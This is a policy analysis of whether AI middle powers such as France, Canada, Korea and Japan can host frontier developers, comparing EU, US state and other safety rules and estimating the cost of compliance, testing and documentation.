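# Safety Compliance Costs and Whether Middle Powers Can Build Frontier AI

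## Middle powers, frontier models and the question to be decided

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising medical records, and other companies can build products on top of it. The organisations that train frontier models, called frontier developers, are concentrated in the United States and China. In other countries, banks and ministries buy the models, and security services have to deal with attackers who use them.

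Some of those governments want frontier models of their own, while others would be content to buy them if they could count on continued access. Lawmakers in several places have begun to require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, document the results, secure their systems and report serious accidents. Compliance takes money and time. If safety rules keep a country from having a frontier developer, its government has a reason to loosen them. If the obstacle is instead money or computing power, loosening the rules reduces protection without creating an industry.

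### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a "middle power" is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still gives it some control over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Such a state cannot regulate a model's development, because that happens outside its territory, but it can set conditions on the model's sale and use.

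To apply the definition, Schwab and colleagues need a test for "frontier", and they base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, but outsiders can estimate it, and more of it has generally meant a more capable model, so lawmakers use it as a stand-in. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold. They count a state as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model with that much compute by 30 July 2026.

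The location of a company's headquarters counts, not where it does its research. The sample includes the United Kingdom even though Google DeepMind has its main office in London, presumably because DeepMind's owner, Google, is American.

France and Canada are borderline cases. Each has a company that trains and releases its own general-purpose models, Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto. Schwab and colleagues still count both countries as middle powers because the estimated compute for both companies' models is below 10^26.

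Both companies have moved since that July cut-off. In October Mistral launched Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training). According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, the company trained it from scratch over roughly two months, on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. That is enough for a rough estimate of the training compute. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training, and two months is about 5.2 × 10^6 seconds:

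4,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

Real training runs operate well below the rated speed. At 40 per cent of it, the total would be about 2 × 10^25 operations. Both this total and the one at the rated speed are above the EU's threshold and below California's, so France would remain a middle power on this test. Mistral reports three more weeks of training before publishing the final version. That would raise the total, but it is unlikely to have caused the fivefold increase that the lower estimate would need to reach California's threshold.

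Cohere has become harder to classify for a different reason. In September it agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the new company would keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. If it ever trained a model above the line, Canada and Germany could each claim to host a frontier developer.

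Other writers define middle powers differently. Definitions in international relations usually rest on military and material strength, regional influence, behaviour in multilateral bodies and how a state describes itself. In writing on AI, the policy analyst Anton Leicht uses the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject wealth as a criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers of any country in their sample.

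*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries by how many layers of the "AI stack" they lead in, rather than drawing a single dividing line. The layers run from minerals, energy and chips through data and models to applications and governance. This ranking puts the European Union in the top group with the United States and China, because its member states together lead in every layer except computing hardware. The United Kingdom, India and Japan come next, with strength in several layers, and Canada and Germany rank as specialists in one or two.

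The ranking is useful for deciding where a country has bargaining power. For the decision at issue here, hosting a frontier developer is the better test, since the decision is whether a state without one should try to get one. On that test the EU is a middle power despite its strength in other layers. (A middle power that succeeded would, of course, stop being one.)

### The frontier in late 2026

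*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the highest-scoring public model on 3 December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. It used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a score meant to put older and newer models on one scale. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the scores that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had given to leading models by late October, which were close together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 55. Three American models tied at 53: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. None of these five models comes from a middle power.

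Unlike the other four, Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. The others are closed, and customers can use them only through services that the developer or its partners control. For a middle power, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one is therefore roughly the capability it would give up to avoid depending on a foreign company's continued permission.

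Raschka measures that distance as the number of days since a public closed model first matched the open model's score. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An open model's lag grows until its developer releases a successor. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. These figures may be too low, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

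Other measurements give similar or larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026 on its own index of general capability, a gap it compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

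A benchmark score is one product of an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Both companies and governments run evaluations, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. Some of these institutes now have "security" or "standards" in their names. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a test in which a model receives a software vulnerability and must develop a complete working attack from it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen,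 2026).

Governments can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to prepare for attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. This time matters because nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once a developer has released them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

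Mistral Large 4 is the best-documented recent model built in a middle power. At launch, Mistral described it as competitive with the strongest open models. In blind code comparisons that the company published with the weights, graders preferred it to Kimi K3 on 64 per cent of prompts and to Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22 per cent. Mistral chose these comparisons, which cover only coding and predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. With those cautions, the results place Europe's largest recent effort among the leading open models and clearly behind the closed frontier.

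### Sovereign AI

Governments often describe their response to this position as "sovereign AI", meaning public spending or policy intended to give a country control over AI models, computing or data. Few analysts recommend that a country make everything itself, though the phrase can suggest it. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions about AI, and conclude that almost no country could feasibly control the full stack. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reaches the same view of Europe, Japan, South Korea and others, and recommends that they keep enough capacity and choice to avoid being at the mercy of one supplier or government.

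Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two leading powers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several. None of them requires a national frontier model. The case for having one anyway rests largely on the fear of losing access to foreign models. That fear grew in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

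### A developer's costs and a foreign supplier's costs

Safety compliance cost is everything a developer spends or gives up because of safety rules: staff, tests, documents, security, delay and legal exposure. Debates about middle powers often fail to distinguish two kinds of this cost. A new domestic developer must meet the rules to build and sell its model, while a foreign company such as OpenAI must meet them to serve customers in the country. The same law can impose both costs, but their effects are very different.

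Much of the difference comes from fixed costs, which stay about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of duties costs 10 million euros a year. That is 5 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of 200 million euros, and 0.05 per cent for a foreign supplier with revenue of 20 billion. The small developer may have to drop a research project to pay for it. The large supplier will hardly notice the expense, but it can also release its model late in that country or not at all, which the small developer usually cannot do. The country's users would then have to wait for the model or go without it.

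How much a foreign supplier has to spend also depends on whether it can treat each market separately, and Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. Christoph argues that a company can use the same trained model everywhere while preparing full documentation for European customers and less for the rest, which is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments for developers, will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

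The two arguments may apply to different duties. A requirement to publish a risk assessment is easy to confine to one market, but a requirement to train a model to refuse to help with weapons is harder to confine because it changes the product. Christoph accepts this kind of exception for frontier models, where safety measures might eventually require changes to the model. So a government needs to know which sort of duty it is imposing before it can assume that its rules will be cheap for foreign suppliers or will change how suppliers behave elsewhere.

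A developer that sells in several countries can also have to pay for the same test more than once. Mutual recognition is an agreement that one jurisdiction will accept tests or certificates from another instead of repeating them. It goes further than joint testing, such as the British and American institutes carried out on Kimi K3, because two governments can run a test together without promising to rely on each other's results in future.

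### The order of the decision

An adviser first has to establish which safety rules would bind a new developer in this country, above what size of model, and in which markets. There may be fewer of these rules than the public debate suggests, since most of what middle powers have written about general-purpose AI is not binding law. The adviser then has to estimate the cost of complying with them, including the cost of delay.

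The cost of safety compliance means little to a government until it is compared with the other costs of building frontier AI. If safety duties account for 1 per cent of what a frontier developer must spend, and chips, electricity and researchers account for the rest, repealing the duties will not create a developer. If they account for a third, or delay a release by a year, the case for changing them is much stronger. This comparison has to come before any argument about relocation, because companies have little reason to move their training abroad to escape a minor cost.

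If the cost of compliance is large enough to matter, a government also has to ask where development would move and whether that would make the world safer. Having fewer countries develop frontier models might make supervision easier, but it might also leave everyone else more dependent on the decisions of one or two governments. A ministry of industry and a national security council could reasonably weigh those effects differently.

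Only then does a government have a sound basis for choosing whether to build alone, build with other countries, follow some months behind the frontier, or buy. The costs differ by route. A government that buys needs to know what its rules cost foreign suppliers, and one that builds needs to know what they cost a company with few customers and a large computing bill. On any route, some of the cost will come from repeated tests and paperwork that add nothing to safety, and the last step is to remove that duplication.

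## Which safety rules a new frontier developer would face

An adviser can list the duties rule by rule, recording the same details for each. The first is what triggers the rule, usually an amount of training compute and sometimes a level of revenue. The second is whether the rule applies where a company sells a model, where it builds the model, or both. The rest are the duties and their deadlines, the body that enforces them, and the largest penalty. Many documents that governments publish as AI rules carry no penalty, so they belong on a separate list, though they can still matter in practice.

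### The EU AI Act

The Act sets two tiers of duties for providers, the companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. The lower tier starts at about 10^23 FLOP, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Providers in this tier must document the model, share information with regulators and with companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

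The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model above its 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider can try to rebut that presumption with evidence about its model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also place a model below the threshold in this tier. Providers in this tier must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Providers that release a model's weights for free are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

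The experts who drafted the detailed guidance for this tier wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that guidance. They warn that the 10^25 threshold could take in hundreds of models within a few years, and they ask the Commission to raise it or to give companies a quick way to contest it. They are especially worried about developers some months behind the frontier. Mistral, for example, would have the same duties for Mistral Large 4, at an estimated 2 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as American developers have for the models ahead of it, unless Mistral won a rebuttal.

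The Act describes the upper-tier duties in a few broad phrases. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply.

A provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing a systemic-risk model. A signatory must then finalize a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks or at least two weeks before release, whichever comes first. The framework sets out when the company will run lighter tests during development, how much risk it will accept, what protections it will add as risk rises, and who is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days and review the framework at least once a year.

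**Risk assessment.** Before release, the company must complete a full assessment that identifies the risks its model could pose and describes how each could lead to harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and models that escape human control. For each risk, the company gathers evidence from outside the model, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations can include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and human uplift studies, which measure how much the model adds to what people could already do.

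The company then compares the results with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is acceptable, the company can go ahead with development or release. Otherwise, it has to add protections and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withdraw the model. The Code prescribes this process but sets no common threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies could run similar tests and reach different decisions, provided each can justify its criteria to the AI Office.

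**Outside evaluation.** The Act lets a company do its own testing, but the Code requires independent evaluators. According to CSIS, a company can skip them if its model is similar to one that already counts as safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified experts. The first exception could help a developer that trails the frontier, though it would have to show that the two models are comparable. After release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including ones with few safety restrictions.

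**Security and reporting.** The company must protect the model's weights against theft until it publishes them or retires the model. For an open-weight developer, that duty ends on release day. Before release the company also sends the AI Office a Model Report covering its risk analysis, test results, protections and outside evaluations. If something then goes wrong, the deadline for a report depends on the harm:

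- two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted;
- five days after a major breach of cybersecurity;
- ten days if someone dies;
- fifteen days for harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

The Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies and for those slightly larger, but a developer with $200 million in revenue may be too big to qualify.

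#### Who has signed, and what signing is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, the three middle-power developers discussed earlier. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta complained that the Code was too restrictive and did not sign. No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported on the first signatories, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are still not on the Commission's list.

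A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and prove it some other way. Signing makes this easier but does not establish compliance. Schwab and colleagues explain that only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance under the Act, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The regulator has already approved the Code, so a new developer would probably need more legal work to design an alternative than to follow it.

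#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the new powers let the AI Office demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The Office can also fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

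That formula is harder on small companies. For a company with a turnover below 500 million euros, 3 per cent of turnover is less than 15 million, so the maximum fine stays at 15 million. A company with a turnover of 100 million euros could therefore face a fine of 15 per cent of its turnover.

The Office is unlikely to begin with fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the Office's first tool and formal powers as the next step if those fail. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. By late November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026)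 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Staffing may limit enforcement of the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100. A small unit may well concentrate on the largest providers, but a new developer cannot count on being overlooked.

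### California and New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act starts at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Compute used for later modifications counts toward the threshold, so a developer can cross it by continuing to train an existing model. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

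Both laws also use a revenue test to distinguish large frontier developers from others. According to the chart in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a "frontier developer" is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue. Summaries often get this test wrong. CSIS, for example, treats revenue above $500 million as a condition for being covered at all. Gluck's chart is the better guide because it cites the individual provisions.

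Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, including its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

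Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company judges dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and controls risks from its internal use of a model. In California, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of internal-use risks every three months. New York also has a registration programme, which requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the programme's running costs.

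These duties cover a narrower set of dangers than the EU's. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human control, or a model escaping its developer's control. Neither law requires particular tests. Penalties are also lower than the EU's, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. California's attorney general can seek these penalties only against large frontier developers.

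### Federal access and outside auditors in the United States

The US government has relied on agreements with developers, not laws, to test models before release. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before releasing them publicly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the British AISI, has pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered a mandatory process after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself.

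A foreign developer has no US federal duty to submit its model for testing. It might still benefit commercially from volunteering, since American customers may come to expect the test.

Rules on outside auditors come mainly from the states and vary by state. California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills, and their final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in its frontier AI bill, SB 315, which legislators had approved by June 2026. A company that plans to sell in Illinois should budget for an independent evaluation and check whether the bill's size tests cover it.

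### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea is the only middle power outside the EU that has enacted a general AI law with a compute threshold. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, and the implementing decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A model must also meet tests of whether it is state of the art and how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be a systemic-risk model in the EU but fall below Korea's threshold.

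The Korean law requires AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks. Schwab and colleagues found that it refers to risks to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but does not name weapons or loss of control. A developer that had completed the EU's assessment would probably have already covered most of these risks.

Japan has no binding law on general-purpose models. Its strictest document is a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which requires testing before release and again after a major update. The guideline applies only to companies that sell to the government. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that Japanese companies nevertheless take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a developer based there should treat such guidance as more than advice.

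The United Kingdom has many more documents but no more binding duties for developers. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 relevant British provisions. The 12 binding ones are all in two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on providers of general-purpose models. AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit, but it has no legal power to demand a model or order changes to one.

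### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

These cases are typical of middle powers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. AI models helped extract the text, and the researchers checked each entry against the original document. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

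The search found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Only 6 of 136 evaluation provisions are in binding law, and most of those do not apply to the company that built the model. Brazil's, for example, requires audits of the AI that its courts use.

According to the study's abstract, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the body of the study also counts Article 30 of the Korean law as one. The safest reading is that the EU has the only undisputed duty of this kind and that Korea may have a second.

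The 22 per cent figure measures how much of this material is law. It doesn't measure how strict the law is, because a demanding article counts the same as a minor one. The study also leaves out defence rules and took its framework partly from the EU's own legislation, so the EU was likely to score well. Still, the main pattern does not depend on the exact counts. Governments such as Britain's and Japan's have almost no safety law of their own that they could repeal to help a new frontier developer.

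Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have draft laws that would create binding duties for developers, though none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts told researchers they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

### Rules that follow the market and rules that follow the builder

The EU's duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Mistral moved to Montreal but still sold its models in France, its duties would not change. A company in Seoul that sold an identical model only in Korea would have none of these duties.

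New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, even in part, so training a model there is enough to trigger it. California's law is not explicitly limited to developers based in the state, and the governor presented it as reaching further. It would be prudent for a foreign company that sells in California to assume that it is covered.

Other rules depend more on the company's home or its customers. Japan's testing requirements apply to government contracts. American export controls, such as the June order against two Anthropic models, apply to American models abroad, and no other government can exempt its users from such an order. A domestic model not subject to American controls would avoid this problem, but that is an argument about access rather than safety duties.

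The strictest rules for a new developer in a middle power will therefore usually come from the places where it wants customers. Its own government can help it comply, but only the EU and the American states can change those rules. Unlike most middle powers, France and Germany have a vote on the EU's rules, but they cannot change them alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and has annual revenue of 200 million dollars. A few years later, its revenue has risen to 600 million dollars and it trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It sells in every market in the table. For simplicity, one euro equals one dollar.

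| Rule | First model, $200 million revenue | Second model, $600 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All systemic-risk duties; maximum fine €15 million | Same duties; maximum fine €18 million |
| California SB 53 | None | Transparency report, incident reports, employee protections, published framework, quarterly risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Transparency report, incident reports, published framework, registration and fee |
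| South Korea | Outside the 10^26 class | Compute test met; depends on the other two tests |
| Japan | None binding, except in government contracts | Same |
| United Kingdom | None binding on the model's developer; voluntary testing | Same |
| US federal government | Voluntary pre-release testing | Same |

The EU's duties apply first and barely change as the company grows, though the maximum fine falls from 7.5 per cent of revenue to 3 per cent. California and New York add no duties at the first stage and substantial ones at the second, although much of what they add repeats EU requirements. A company that already had a framework for the AI Office could build on it for California, but it would have to publish the document and also meet American reporting deadlines.

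The example assumes that compute and revenue grow together, which may not happen with a sovereign AI programme. A government could pay for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by a company that earned only 200 million dollars. Under California and New York law, that company would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to produce transparency and incident reports, but it would not have to publish a framework or register in New York.

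A developer could lose that relief because of who owns it. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a developer controlled by a national telecoms or industrial group with more than $500 million of revenue would count as large from its first training run above 10^26 FLOP.

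## What the safety duties cost

The developer in the worked example trains its model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so all of the EU's systemic-risk duties would apply from its first release. To meet them, it would need staff to run tests and write documents, paid outside experts, and better security for the model's weights. Compliance may also delay the release. Public estimates of staff costs and fees are fairly detailed. Estimates for security and delay are much rougher, and most come from studies of other questions.

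### The estimate of December 2023

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, appears to be the only public estimate that prices the duties on general-purpose models line by line. It was published as EU negotiators were about to settle the AI Act, and it prices the European Parliament's proposed Article 28b, the strictest set of duties for general-purpose models then under discussion. The final Act has different provisions, so the memo is out of date, but its arithmetic is still a good starting point because each assumption is visible.

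The Future Society first estimated what a company invests to build a model, counting chips, other hardware, a year of staff costs and electricity. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the estimate was about 457 million euros. The Future Society then estimated three costs that Article 28b would add for each new model.

The Future Society assumed that a company would need five more employees for three months to do internal evaluation. Three would work on operations and legal matters at 200,000 euros a year each. The other two would be researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses, at 424,906 euros a year each, a salary taken from an Anthropic job advertisement. The five salaries come to about 362,500 euros for three months. The Future Society also assumed that the work takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute.

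A one-month external evaluation costs about 92,000 euros. That covers ten days of an expert's time at 3,000 dollars a day, about 34,000 euros for the developer's own staff to help the evaluators, and 30,000 euros in fixed fees. The Future Society assumed that a model at 10^24 FLOP had a 10 per cent chance of failing and needing a second evaluation, which brings the expected cost to 101,162 euros. At 10^26 FLOP, it assumed a three-month evaluation and a 90 per cent chance of failure, which raises the expected cost to 410,201 euros.

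The Future Society estimates that documentation and quality management (the procedures a company uses to check its own work) cost 360,000 euros at every size, based on the European Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | about €483,000 | about €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
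| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €824,000 | about €981,000 | about €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

Compliance costs are mostly fixed. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, they rise by a factor of about 1.7 while investment rises by a factor of about 33, so their share of investment falls to about a nineteenth of what it was.

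Fixed costs also help explain why much higher percentages circulate. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues that complying with the AI Act could take up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. That estimate predates the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. A bill of 360,000 euros is 17 per cent of the cost of a 2.1 million euro project but 0.02 per cent of the cost of a 2 billion euro one, so an adviser needs to know a project's cost to interpret the percentage.

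The Future Society's estimates of compliance costs as a share of investment depend on how it measured investment. It counted the full purchase price of the chips, although a company can reuse them for its next model. With rented chips, the investment would be smaller and the share larger. The Future Society also assumed staff costs of 41 million euros for every model size, based on half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. At 10^24 FLOP, that is more than two-thirds of the investment. At the same size, a start-up with a tenth of those staff costs would invest about 23 million euros, and compliance would cost about 3.5 per cent of this investment.

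The Future Society called its result an upper bound because Article 28b was the strictest text available. That is reasonable for the items it priced, but its three cost lines omit some duties in the Code of Practice, such as protecting model weights and reporting serious incidents.

The Future Society also estimated only the cost of the extra work, assuming that every affected company already had a team attacking its own models. That assumption was reasonable for the few companies then training models above 10^24 FLOP, but a new developer in Toronto or Seoul may also have to pay for such a team.

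### Staff and documents

Five people working for three months do 1.25 person-years of work, but the duties now last much longer than three months. Reporting deadlines can be as short as 24 hours, so someone who can recognise a reportable incident has to be reachable at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes nearly five people on 35-hour contracts. A company that already runs an online service will have engineers on call, and adding this task to their work costs much less than employing five more people.

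Developers seldom publish how many people work on compliance. A small developer might manage with eight people: a few to write and update the framework and model reports, a lawyer, and the rest to organise tests and deal with incidents. At an assumed 150,000 euros each a year, they would cost 1.2 million euros annually. That already exceeds The Future Society's total for a model at 10^25 FLOP.

It is hard to tell how much of this spending is due to the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of that work would have happened anyway, since Anthropic adopted its first such policy in 2023, before any of these laws applied. The index also criticised the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds,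 genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. If regulators come to require these, compliance will cost more than today's spending suggests.

Software may reduce the cost of compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that developers will have to automate checks of AI systems because people cannot do them by hand at the speed and scale that regulation will require. If developers succeed, yearly staff costs would fall, but someone would first have to pay to build the tools.

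### Testing

The Future Society priced evaluations as people's time plus fees, with no separate line for computing. That made sense when most tests consisted of questions that a model answered once. Many tests are now agentic, meaning the model works through a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser or code editor. One attempt can take many steps, and the tester pays for the computing used in each one.

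Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the EvalEval Coalition's work to share test results, collected prices in April. They cover one pass through the whole test with one model or agent:

| Test | What the model has to do | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Answer questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
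| GAIA | Complete general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because the price depends on the model and on the software that manages its steps. In one comparison, that software alone changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33. A developer cannot always choose the cheapest setup, because a test for dangerous abilities is only convincing if the tester has seriously tried to bring them out. A since-replaced version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required testers to show that researchers with realistic resources could not get useful results from the model.

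Testing reliability costs even more, because agents are erratic and each test has to be repeated. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks once each. Running each test eight times, enough for a statistically credible result, would have cost about $320,000. On one customer-service test, the success rate can fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs.

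Running the same nine benchmarks on a single model would cost roughly $4,400 for one pass and $36,000 for eight. Repeating the eight passes on five versions of the model during training would cost $180,000. Eight passes of PaperBench would add about $76,000. A developer could spend about $250,000 on computing for tests that the 2023 estimate did not list separately. That is a significant sum for a university or a small safety institute, but Hugging Face calls it a rounding error for a model that costs $50 million to $100 million to train.

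Testers can cut the cost of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 by dropping most of the questions, and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agentic tests, they can cut the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, so testing will probably become more expensive as more tests become agentic.

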